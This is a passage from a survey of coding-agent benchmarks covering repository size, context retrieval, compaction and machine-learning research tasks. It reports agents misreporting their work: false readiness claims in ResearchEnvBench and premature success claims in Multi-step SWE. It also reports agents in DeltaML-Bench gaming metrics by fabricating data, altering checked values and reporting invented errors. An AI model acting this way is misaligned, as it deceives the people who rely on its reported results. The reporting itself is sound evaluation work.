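*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger repositories and found almost no loss in performance for the strongest models. In each task, the agent must decide whether a known security flaw in a library affects a project that uses it. For example, the flaw might be in an image library's code for reading TIFF files, while the project only ever opens PNG files. A scanner that compares version numbers would raise an alarm, but the project is safe because it never runs the faulty code.

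The benchmark has 75 cases from 35 projects, and security experts labelled each case by hand. The median project has about 273,000 lines and the largest about 4 million. The agent receives only the code and the flaw's identification number. It has to look up the flaw on the web, find where the project uses the library and work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. It then answers "affected" or "not affected", and chooses a reason if it answers "not affected".

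Shi and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, the measure used in GraphWalks. To study the effect of repository size, they sorted the cases by lines of code and calculated F1 for overlapping groups of 25.

| Model | All 75 cases (%) | Group with the largest repositories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.2 | 71.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.2% on the smallest repositories and 12 points lower on the largest. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models are more sensitive to size. The evidence for that is thin, because only 22 of the 75 cases are truly affected. A typical group of 25 contains about seven of them, and missing one more would lower F1 by around 9 points. DeepSeek also did as well on the largest repositories as overall, which suggests that the smallest group may have been unusually easy for it.

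The strong models' results are uncertain for the same reason, but a collapse like the one in RepoMod-Bench would have been visible. Opus 4.6 averaged about 297,000 tokens per case. At 8 to 20 tokens a line, a typical project of 273,000 lines has 2.2 to 5.5 million tokens. The agent therefore can't have read more than about a seventh of it, and this selective reading was evidently enough.

Choosing the right reason was harder than giving the right verdict, and scores for choosing the reason varied more in large repositories. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average F1 of 73.5% across the possible answers. But when Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which it gave the same common wrong reason, they found that the evidence also supported that reason in four.

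Programming language could also distort the comparison by size. The Java projects have a median of 546,000 lines, compared with 90,000 for Go, so the largest group probably contains a lot of Java. Scores were highest on Go and lowest on Python, whose projects are mid-sized. These differences between languages could hide a small penalty for size or make one appear where none exists.

### Size of the repository and size of the change

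The two benchmarks conflict only if repository size is what makes a task hard. Their results would be consistent if agents handle large repositories well but large changes badly. In RepoMod-Bench, the work grows with the repository because the agent has to reproduce everything the program does. In VEX-Bench, the agent gives one verdict and one reason, however large the project is.

CropChat is a benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 repositories in 14 programming languages. Lu and colleagues built it from public records of developers working with coding agents. They used language models to group the conversations and code changes that served the same goal, describe each task, and create hidden tests. A solution has to pass every test and a code quality review by a model.

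Four models each attempted every task three times in each of three harnesses, for a total of 36 attempts per task. The table compares tasks that no attempt solved with tasks that at least one attempt solved.

| Median for each group | Never solved (61 tasks) | Solved at least once (178 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed in the developers' solution | 766 | 367.5 |
| Files changed | 11 | 7 |
| Length of the task description, in characters | 3,116 | 2,516.5 |

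Lu and colleagues compared tasks within the same repository, so differences between repositories in size, language or quality can't explain the results. The correlation with success was −0.416 for lines changed (95% confidence interval −0.524 to −0.316) and −0.345 for files changed. These correlations are the best evidence here that larger changes are in themselves harder for agents.

It is less clear why large tasks are harder. The length of the task description had about the same correlation with success, −0.425, and longer descriptions usually contain more requirements. An agent may fail a large task because it has to write more code or because it has more chances to miss a requirement. The 45-minute time limit probably matters little, since agents reached it in under 4% of attempts.

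Faulty tests may matter more. Lu and colleagues checked 30 tasks whose tests they had revised, and the tests still rejected 34% of the Terra patches that Astra judged correct. Tests for larger tasks check more details and can be wrong in more places. Part of the penalty could therefore come from the grading.

Lu and colleagues also built 56 tasks in the same way from a single company repository of 473,300 lines. Terra's success rate on these was 15.5% to 20.8%, depending on the harness, compared with 25.2% to 26.4% on CropChat. This small gap could be due to the repository's size, the fact that it is private, or chance, given so few tasks.

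The company repository stood out for patches that worked but broke the project's conventions. The quality review rejected 12.6% of the patches that had passed the tests there, compared with 2.1% on CropChat. In one CropChat patch, for example, GPT-5.5 redesigned a website's home page correctly but put closing brackets on new lines, which violated a setting in the repository's formatting configuration. Such a setting is easy to find, but an agent has to think to look for it.

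This distinction applies to different tasks on the same machine learning codebase. Finding out why a resumed training run kept its old learning rate means following a few paths through Megatron-LM's half a million lines, which is closer to the work in VEX-Bench. Replacing the library's whole configuration system would be closer to RepoMod-Bench because it would require changes throughout the code.

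### Changes that must all succeed

Each task in WideSWE is a feature or bug fix that requires changes in two or three repositories, and the agent solves it only if all of them pass their tests. Wang and colleagues took 120 such tasks from real software projects. The developers' changes have a median of 416 lines in 13 files. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved the most tasks, 42.5%, although it succeeded in 63.6% of the individual repositories.

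Most of this difference comes from requiring every repository to pass, because the chances of passing each one are multiplied together, as they are for the modules in the warmup example.

| Repositories to change | Tasks | Success per repository (%) | Expected task success if independent (%) | Actual task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 107 | 63.1 | 39.8 | 43.0 |
| Three | 13 | 66.7 | 29.6 | 38.5 |

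Sol did no worse per repository on tasks with three repositories. Its lower rate of complete success on those tasks could be entirely because more parts had to work. This is weak evidence, though, because the three-repository group had only 13 tasks.

In 59% of Sol's failures, it changed every required repository but made a mistake in at least one. In another 38%, it overlooked a repository or wrongly treated it as needing no change. One failed task required two programs to exchange structured error information. Sol made both programs send and receive plain text instead, and the tests it wrote passed because they also expected plain text.

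Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 10.8% of tasks, and its problem was different. In about half of its failures, it recognised a necessary change but never made it. Yet it had almost matched Astra on DeepSWE. It ran in Claude Code, a harness built for another company's models, which may have held it back. Even so, the contrast shows that a model's score on one coding benchmark may be a poor guide to how well it does another kind of coding work.

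Wang and colleagues also tested whether a smaller workspace helps. On each of 89 tasks, they ran Sol once with all the repositories together and then separately in each repository that needed a change, using the same instructions.

| Tasks | All repositories together (%) | Each repository separately (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 bug fixes | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| 60 features | 43.3 | 31.7 |
| All 89 | 40.4 | 36.0 |

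The overall difference is only four tasks, and 20 tasks changed outcome in one direction or the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The separate runs also needed about three times as many requests to the model. They fixed 60% of the repositories the agent had left untouched in the joint run, but only 9% of those it had tried and failed to fix. Separate runs can therefore get the agent to do work it would have skipped, but they rarely correct work it has misunderstood.

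Seeing several repositories can also help. In one task, two repositories needed the same behaviour. When the model worked on both together, it compared its two versions, noticed a difference and corrected it, while separate runs left errors in both. Hiding everything outside the file being edited would therefore be a poor general remedy.

Zeng and colleagues tested longer sequences of work with Multi-step SWE, a set of 69 tasks that each chain together 5 to 15 engineering requests on the same code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it version by version to 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left in the previous step, including any mistakes.

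Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the best result, completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. All nine models failed on the same 38 of the 69 tasks. The tasks average 8.3 steps, so a success rate of about 82% per step would produce a similar result if steps were independent, but they aren't, since an early mistake can spoil later work. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. In 34 of the tasks, the agent builds the program from scratch, so a large existing repository can't be the main difficulty in those.

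The size of the code change explains only part of these results. SWE Atlas questions require no change to the code, yet the top models passed only about 30% of them at launch. Like the larger coding tasks, these questions require many details to be right at once, so an agent that traced nine of ten events correctly would still fail. The number of details that must all be correct may therefore predict difficulty better than the number of lines an agent has to write. This would also fit RepoReason's finding that accuracy falls as an answer combines more inputs.

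### The size penalty in newer models

These benchmarks don't yet show whether newer models' performance drops less as projects or changes grow. Li and colleagues tested RepoMod-Bench on models from late 2025, which several later releases have replaced. Lu and colleagues published one correlation for all their models together, so it can't show whether large changes affected Kimi K3, the best model, less than the others. In VEX-Bench, the stronger models seemed less sensitive to repository size than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but these models were released within a few months of each other and the comparison rests on very few cases.

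The low scores on Multi-step SWE show that a model from September 2026 still does poorly on long chains of changes. No older model's score is available for comparison, so the scores don't show whether models have improved. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a more recent example of a large rewrite outside benchmarks.

Rerunning RepoMod-Bench with current agents would help, but a smaller gap between small and large projects would not necessarily mean that the new models handle size better. Agents already score 91.3% on the smallest projects, so any general improvement would appear mainly in the large ones and narrow the gap. A fairer comparison would run an old and a new model in the same harness on small and large changes to the same repository, all difficult enough that no model comes close to a perfect score.

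## Experiments with search, retrieval and summarised context

In most repository benchmarks, the model, the harness and the method of choosing code all vary together. A few experiments hold the model fixed and change only what it reads, which shows more directly how much a better choice of context would help.

### One bug, four ways to supply the code

Suppose a user of a 500,000-line training library reports that they resumed a run with a new learning rate and nothing changed. The cause is spread across three files. As in the earlier NVIDIA example, the scheduler's flag for using the checkpoint's values is on by default, and the main configuration file turns it off. But one launch script creates the scheduler directly without reading the configuration, so the flag stays on.

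The simplest approach is to load everything. At the rates given earlier, the library has about 4 to 10 million tokens, so a million-token window would leave out at least three-quarters of it. If the launch script is in the part left out, the model can't find the cause. A larger window would hold the script, along with dozens of similar ones that work correctly.

Embedding retrieval picks out passages by meaning. A program cuts the code into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, so that chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program does the same with the bug report and scores each chunk by

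similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

where q is the report's vector and c is the chunk's. It then gives the model the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps ten of them. But the library has many passages about learning rates, including tutorials and tests, and these could take all ten places. The launch script creates a scheduler without mentioning the learning rate, so it may score low.

A structural index, built by a parser, lists where each function and class is defined, which files import it and which functions call it. Looking up the scheduler returns every script that creates one, including the faulty script. The index can miss connections that exist only as text, such as a class name written as a string in a configuration file. It also doesn't record why someone turned a flag on.

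In agentic search, the agent might search for "learning_rate", open the scheduler, notice the flag and search for its name. That search finds the configuration file, where the flag is off, so the agent could wrongly conclude that the flag isn't the problem. The faulty script has the bug because it doesn't contain the flag's name, so the agent has to search for the scheduler's name to find the script. Each file the agent opens also takes up space in the context window.

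### An index in place of the code

Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AOCI*, tested a richer kind of index, which a language model writes for other models to read. Each file gets an entry that lists its role, related files, interfaces and keywords for design details such as rate limits. Entries usually take fewer than 200 tokens for important files and fewer than 50 for minor ones.

The team wrote 30 questions about each of four web projects of roughly 58,000 to 148,000 lines of code each. A third of the questions asked where the project implements something, a third asked for all the files or fields involved in something, and a third asked how a process works across files. Three models answered every question under six conditions that differed only in the context supplied.

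| Context | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Relevant files only (oracle) | 90.1 |
| AOCI index | 65.0 |
| Raw code, up to 200,000 tokens | 38.0 |
| Prose summaries | 35.6 |
| Map of functions and classes | 34.9 |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 34.4 |

The index used about a fifth as many tokens as the raw code. For the raw-code condition, Liu and colleagues chose files by size and included only 25% to 40% of each project's files, so it didn't test loading everything, and the answer was often missing from the input. The oracle score is a generous upper limit, because a model that receives only the relevant files has little left to do on questions about where something is.

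The index did best on questions about locating code, scoring 97.7%. On questions that asked for a complete list, it scored 45.7%, about 7 points above raw code. In one project, where many of these list questions asked for exact names such as database fields, raw code scored 10.5 points higher than the index. The index describes such details in general terms and omits the names, so an engineer who needs the exact value of a flag would still have to open the file.

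The team tested each part of the index by removing them one at a time on the largest project. Removing the design keywords lowered the overall score from 73.5% to 53.5%, and removing the lists of related files lowered the score on complete-list questions from 45.9% to 25.4%. Removing the compact codes that classify each file made no clear difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from the information in the index rather than its special notation.

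Liu and colleagues also compared AOCI with three coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, on 19 development tasks. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.6. AOCI used an estimated 4.3 million tokens and left no defects, while the agents used 41 to 51 million tokens each and left 39 defects in total.

This second comparison is much weaker. AOCI team members who had built the systems carried out the tasks. In the AOCI condition, they worked with the model through a chat interface, so their own knowledge could have guided it. The model that looked for defects had the AOCI index loaded, so it might have overlooked whatever the index left out. Some of the team work for the company that maintains the AOCI platform, and the team has filed patents on the method.

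In one task, four database queries needed a new field, and all three agents found only two of them. Each edit could be correct by itself while the change was incomplete. A fix to the learning rate bug would be incomplete in the same way if it missed the launch script.

### Search tools in CodeScaleBench

Sourcegraph, which sells code search, tested its product on its own benchmark, *CodeScaleBench* (2026), which has 370 tasks from more than 40 repositories, including Linux and Kubernetes. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted tasks in two conditions. In one, it had all the code on its own disk and ordinary search commands. In the other, it had no local code and used 13 Sourcegraph tools, which could search by keyword or meaning and trace where other code uses a function.

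The Sourcegraph tools reduced the average cost of a task from $0.73 to $0.51 and the agent's working time by 38%. The agent found 27.7% of the relevant files, up from 12.7% without the tools. Scores rose by 11.5% on tasks about understanding code, 10.3% on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 9.9% on bug fixes. These gains are relative, so an 11.5% gain would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.56. On many other types of task, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

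Finding twice as many relevant files raised scores by about a tenth at best. The agent may often not have needed the extra files, or the measure may have missed some of what the local agent read. On tasks across several repositories, fewer than 1% of the top five files credited to the local agent were relevant, which is surprisingly low for an agent with all the code on its disk. Sourcegraph claims on a shorter page that retrieval quality "directly predicts task success", but is more cautious in its longer report, where it says that better retrieval doesn't always raise scores much.

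Some individual cases show a larger benefit. In Kubernetes, the local agent ran for nearly two hours without finishing a task that the agent with Sourcegraph's tools completed in 89 seconds. In a refactoring of a finance library, according to Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, the local agent changed two of the seven affected files and scored 0.32, while the agent that found all seven scored 0.80. Sourcegraph chose these examples, so they don't show how often such large differences occur.

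Sourcegraph also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the company's tools scored 0.698 on nine tasks, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 with local code scored 0.568. The company picked tasks that depend heavily on finding code, and the two conditions used different models, so this comparison is weak evidence about coding in general.

These results don't show whether embedding retrieval is better than agentic search. Agents with the Sourcegraph tools made 4,813 keyword searches and only 587 natural-language searches, so the gain may come mostly from a fast keyword index and from tools that trace references. AOCI's question test doesn't show it either, because it used keyword retrieval and had no condition in which the model searched for itself. No independent test comparing the two methods with the same model and repositories seems to be available.

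### Keeping the text outside the window

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes software that stores a long input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and how to access it. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. It can also send pieces to other model calls and keep their answers in variables. Only a short extract of anything the code prints enters the main model's context window.

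For the learning rate bug, a program could loop over every launch script and ask a model whether that script creates a scheduler without reading the configuration. The main model would receive only the list of scripts that do. This avoids having to choose the right search term, but it requires a model call for each script.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. They also used the OOLONG test, in which the model must classify nearly every item in a 131,000-token list and combine the results.

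| Model and method | Repository questions (%) | Average cost | OOLONG (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text in the prompt | 24 | $0.13 | 44.0 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 58 | $1.31 | 46.0 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5, text in a variable, no further model calls | 58 | $0.18 | 36.0 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5, text in a variable, with further model calls | 62 | $0.11 | 56.0 | $0.43 |
| Claude Code, text in the prompt | 12 | $2.03 | 40.2 | $3.43 |
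| Claude Code, text in a file | 62 | $1.25 | 48.0 | $0.98 |

Moving the repository from the prompt to a file raised Claude Code's score from 12% to 62% with the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. Much of this gain came from avoiding the limit on context length, because some of the repositories exceeded the model's window when they were in the prompt. OOLONG's inputs fit within GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so its results are better evidence of how well the models used text that fit. The gains on OOLONG were smaller but still clear, at 12 points for GPT-5 and about 8 for Claude Code.

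The two tasks also benefited from different parts of the method. On repository questions, code that searched the text scored only 4 points lower without further model calls. These scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions, so the difference would be two questions. On OOLONG, removing the further calls lowered GPT-5's score by 20 points, because the model then had to classify items by keyword instead of reading each one.

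The method also has problems. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made many more programming errors than GPT-5, scored 66% on repository questions without further calls but only 44% with three levels of further calls. Costs also varied widely, because some runs kept making calls without finding an answer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports unnecessary calls, long delays and very high token use.

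### Instruction files

At the start of a session, a harness loads project notes, often from a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These notes typically describe the repository's layout, build and test commands, and conventions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of model and agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and on 138 new tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted the tasks once without a file and once with a model-generated file, and attempted the new tasks again with the developers' own file.

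Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents did follow the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 Mini used steps to find and reread the instruction file, which was already in its context window.

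This seems to conflict with AOCI, where an overview of the repository helped a great deal. The results probably differ because the models in AOCI's question test couldn't search, so the overview was their only way to learn about files outside the input. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents could list folders and search for names themselves. The files these agents were given were also much shorter than AOCI's index. They averaged 641 words, while the index took about 46,000 tokens per question on AOCI's largest project. An overview as detailed as AOCI's might have helped the agents more.

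The tests checked whether the code worked, so they wouldn't measure some of the benefits of an instruction file. A note about where to put closing brackets, for example, wouldn't change the success rate but could prevent the kind of style violation that GPT-5.5 made in CropChat. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to instructions that an agent couldn't get from existing documentation. Their results cover only Python, which models handle well.

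How the notes reach the agent may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found efficiency gains for Codex agents but didn't control for how the notes were delivered. The 2026 paper compares loading the whole file every time with giving the agent a hint about where to look up the notes it needs.

### What compaction loses

Instruction files contain only what a team knew before the session, so compaction has to preserve what the agent found during it. The model that writes the summary has to select which details to keep before the next problem is known.

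Suppose an agent working on the learning rate bug resumes a run with the new schedule. The loss shoots up at a learning rate of 0.000247, so the agent goes back to the old schedule and looks for another cause. The context window then fills, and its contents are replaced by a summary that includes "Tried both schedules; kept the old one." A few hours later, the agent notices that the learning rate seems low and tries the new schedule again, because the summary, though accurate, left out the reason for keeping the old one.

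OpenAI also says that each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. These losses can add up when each summary is based on the one before. If each compaction kept 90% of the important details, five in a row would keep about 59%. Real losses are less regular, because a summariser will probably keep the main goal and drop a number that seems unimportant.

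In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compaction scored 58% on repository questions, close to the 62% for GPT-5 with the text in a variable and further model calls, but it cost about 12 times as much. On research questions over 1,000 documents, compaction scored 70.5%, against 91.3% for the other method. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money, so a better summariser might narrow this gap. Compaction's OOLONG score is weak evidence of how much detail summaries lose, because those inputs fit in the window and probably needed no summary.

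### Finding details in a long conversation

*A Scalable Benchmark for Repository-Oriented Long-Horizon Conversational Context Management* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on methods for recovering details from earlier in a session. Its benchmark, LoCoEval, has 128 conversations about code from 37 repositories. Each conversation has 30 to 70 turns and reaches roughly 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. A model plays the user, who changes requirements, includes misleading details and returns to earlier questions. At the end, the assistant must write one or more functions that pass a set of tests.

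The team first removed functions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write from the repository alone, so the assistant usually needed information from the conversation. Every method except the oracle also gave the model the ten functions from the repository that best matched the request. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed in the half of the benchmark where the user spreads the relevant details over the conversation.

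| Information from the conversation | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Full history | 35.6 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Five most similar turns, found by embedding | 36.9 | 26.9 | 18.1 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 30.6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Mem0 with links to the code | 42.5 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| Relevant details and code only (oracle) | 63.8 | 58.1 | 52.5 |

Embedding retrieval did about as well as the full history for two models and much better for DeepSeek, using roughly a sixth of the tokens. DeepSeek's window holds only 128,000 tokens, so the full-history method had to drop early turns from the longer conversations. GPT-5 mini's window holds 400,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation, but its score was 28 points below the oracle. A larger window would help DeepSeek more than GPT-5 mini.

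Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from each turn and stores them in a database, did worse than retrieving the original turns. Liu and colleagues then changed it to store the location of the related code with each fact, and this version did best. A short note seems to be more useful when the model can trace it back to the original material.

LoCoEval is a limited guide to current coding agents. None of its methods lets the model explore the repository in several steps, and the three models are not among today's strongest. The conversations are also artificial, although the team based some of the user's messages on real programming questions.

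### Codex's notes and default window

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar combination of notes and original material in Codex. When a context window fills, GPT-6 Astra can carry its notes into the next one instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search the earlier windows, including tool output. In the invented case, the agent could search for the failed run and find the loss and learning rate even if its notes mentioned neither. OpenAI launched the feature as an experimental setting and said it would become the default for Astra within weeks.

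OpenAI's announcement reports no measured gain from this feature. A useful test would compare Astra's performance on the same long tasks with compaction and with searchable notes. Astra's high MRCR scores can't replace that test, because they measure recall of text that is still in the window. Searchable history also helps only if the agent searches it, and an agent with no record in its context of trying the new schedule may not search for the result.

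Before this change, OpenAI had kept Codex's default window far below the million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol supported. The Astra announcement doesn't give a reason, though a smaller default avoids the price of long inputs and the fall in Sol's MRCR score on the longest ones. But it fills sooner, so the agent has to compact more often.

The best setting therefore depends on how much the work relies on exact results from earlier in the session. The low default suggests that OpenAI didn't think the extra length was worthwhile for most coding sessions, but it doesn't show that a larger window would produce worse code.

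### What search can replace

For the learning rate bug, the agent can search the library instead of loading it, because the agent needs only three files and the names of the flag and the scheduler connect them. Search works well when the relevant material is in a few places and each contains a clue to the next.

Search is less reliable when the agent needs every instance of something. If it finds two of four database queries, the results don't show that two are missing. A structural index can list every call to a function, but it may miss queries that the code stores as ordinary text. Recursive model calls can check every file, but they use more compute as the project grows. That may be worthwhile for a change that has to cover every instance, but it would be wasteful for most small bugs.

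Better search also can't correct the mistakes a model makes after it has the right material. In LoCoEval, GPT-5 mini failed to write 36% of the functions even with the oracle context. Search also can't find information that isn't in the store it searches, such as the colleague's warning about the diverged run if it is still in a private chat.

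## Agents working in machine learning research repositories

Most of the coding benchmarks described so far use libraries and applications whose tests run quickly and clearly pass or fail. Agents get less of this feedback from machine learning research code. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks that test agents on such code, and many of the failures they report would occur even if the whole project fit in the agent's context window.

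### How research code differs

Research code often runs only with particular versions of other software. A typical project needs compatible versions of Python, PyTorch (the library most of this code uses) and CUDA (NVIDIA's software for computing on its GPUs). Engineers also have to compile some packages for that exact combination. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks avoid the problem by starting the agent in an environment that already works.

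Settings may be in configuration files, launch scripts or the command line, and projects arrange them differently. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FML-bench* that real repositories use different script names and arguments, may train a model in several stages, and have their own evaluation code.

Feedback is slow and noisy. A unit test usually takes seconds and either passes or fails, but a training run can take days, and its result varies with the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed might score 81.2% and 81.6%, so an agent that sees a gain of 0.4 points after one run can't tell whether its change helped.

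A mistake can also make a result worse without failing any test, as when the learning rate stayed stuck at its minimum in the hypothetical resumed run. To notice such a mistake, an engineer needs some idea of how good the result should be.

### Making 44 repositories run

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, tested the setup work that most benchmarks skip. They gave agents 44 research repositories from 2024 or later and asked them to build an environment that could run each project's own code. Each agent started with two GPUs and their drivers, but without PyTorch or tools for compiling packages. It could install software and add files, but it couldn't change the project's existing code. Wang and colleagues then ran a series of hidden checks.

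| Check | Repositories | Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project runs without a GPU (%) | 29 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| Software can access the GPU (%) | 44 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Project runs on one GPU (%) | 43 | 44.2 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| Project runs on several GPUs (%) | 32 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
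| False statements in the agent's report | 44 | 4 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

The agents usually got PyTorch to recognise the GPU, but the project itself then ran on a single GPU in fewer than half of cases. Wang and colleagues traced many failures to missing packages of three kinds: compiled extensions, supporting tools such as experiment loggers, and a second machine learning framework that the agent hadn't expected. The projects' dependency lists often had too little information about these packages.

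In Meta's sapiens repository, for example, two agents installed the mmcv package and could import it without an error. But the training code also needed mmcv's compiled operators, which have to match the versions of PyTorch and CUDA. Each agent spent more than ten minutes and built an environment of over 11 GB, and both failed on the same missing operator.

Agents often concluded from a clean installation log that the project was ready, when starting the training script would have shown that it wasn't. This explains most of their false statements. Codex made fewer false statements mainly because it left uncertain fields blank, but its environments worked no more often than those of the other agents.

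Using more tokens didn't clearly help. NexAU used about 957,000 tokens per repository and Codex about 48,000, yet each got 11 of 32 projects running on several GPUs. The two agents use different models and harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Turning logs into settings

Once a project runs, an engineer has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the model doesn't learn during training. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make these choices, using 30 tasks from 30 repositories. The agent first sees the settings, results and logs of a baseline run. It then chooses the settings for five more runs, one at a time, with access to the records of all earlier runs. In the main experiment, each run uses about a tenth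 of the original training budget.

The score for a task is

(final result − baseline result) / (reported result − baseline result)

where the reported result comes from the project's paper or repository. If the baseline accuracy is 70%, the reported accuracy is 80% and the agent finishes at 74%, the score is 0.4. Huai and colleagues limit each score to between −1 and 1 and count only the fifth run, even if an earlier one was better. They tested 12 agents and three conventional optimisation methods, including these:

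| Method | Average score | Tasks where it beat the baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.175 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without feedback from its own runs | 0.052 | 50.0 |
| BOHB variant (best conventional method) | 0.018 | 45.6 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9 |

Even the best agent failed to beat the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks. Giving it the full training budget raised its average score to 0.472, but it beat the baseline on the same share of tasks. The shortened runs therefore don't explain those failures.

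The test without feedback shows that experiment records can be useful to an agent, since Qwen3-32B's score fell by about two-thirds when it was given only the baseline run. It still did slightly better than the conventional methods, which had the results of all their runs. Part of the agents' advantage therefore probably comes from knowledge of which settings usually work, or from the task description, which the conventional methods didn't receive.

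Some agents found good settings and then moved away from them. Kimi 2.6's average score fell at the fourth run before recovering, and Phi-4-14B also lost part of an early gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had their highest averages after the fifth run. A harness could reduce these losses by keeping the best configuration so far, although noise might make a lucky run look like the best one.

### Improving a published result

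*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents more freedom. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent receives a research paper, its code, the dataset and the published result, and has to beat that result using one NVIDIA H100 GPU. To select the tasks, people spent 15 to 20 minutes on each candidate repository and discarded those they couldn't get running. This probably removed many of the setup problems that agents couldn't solve in ResearchEnvBench.

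The team tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses, Modular and the team's own ARG. Modular is a standard agent that runs commands and edits code. ARG organises attempts as a tree, keeping several promising versions and going back to an earlier one when a line of work fails. It also uses an analysis of each failure to guide debugging, and selects which material to keep in the context window.

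Each combination had 24 hours of running time per task, split into either four runs of up to 6 hours or two runs of up to 12. The table shows the percentage of runs that beat the published result.

| Model | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

In six-hour runs, ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate while using slightly fewer tokens (10.3 million per run versus 11.2 million) and less time. The gain therefore came from how the harness organised the work, not from processing more tokens. ARG's selection of context may have contributed, but Moukpe and colleagues didn't test the parts of the harness separately. Claude gained much less from ARG in the shorter runs and did slightly worse with it in the longer ones.

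Longer runs made each GPT-5 attempt with ARG more likely to succeed, but there were only half as many attempts. The share of tasks with at least one success fell from 62.5% to 56.2%.

Any improvement on the published figure counts as a success in this benchmark, so a success can be very small. On one image classification task, Claude with ARG succeeded in three of four runs, but its average improvement was only 0.083%. Random variation between runs could easily produce a difference of that size. Most of the total improvement came from a few tasks. In six of the eight combinations of model, harness and run length, the median task showed no improvement.

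Some agents gamed the metric, producing a good number without doing the required work. An audit flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour Modular runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour ones, compared with about 10% for GPT-5. It flagged no ARG runs. In a closer study of 45 flagged runs, 23 replaced the real dataset with invented data, 15 replaced the required model with a much simpler one, and 12 returned a fixed number. Some runs did more than one of these.

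In one of Claude's logs, the agent had to predict a property of molecules with an average error below 0.065. It spent over four hours dealing with missing packages, mismatched data shapes and runs that timed out. When even loading PyTorch hung, it generated random data centred on 0.065, altered the values that the automatic checks would inspect, and reported an error of 0.0264.

Gaming may also have inflated the success rates. For an industrial inspection task, Moukpe and colleagues list all four of Claude's six-hour Modular runs as both successes and gaming. If other gamed runs also counted as successes, Claude's true success rate in the Modular harness is below 24.5%, and ARG helped Claude more than the table shows.

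FML-bench has eight tasks in which agents have to improve a standard method for a basic research problem, such as privacy or learning from few examples. Zou and colleagues found that agents that tried more varied ideas tended to get better results. This fits GPT-5's gain from a harness that explores several branches, although FML-bench shows only a correlation.

### Joining a project partway through

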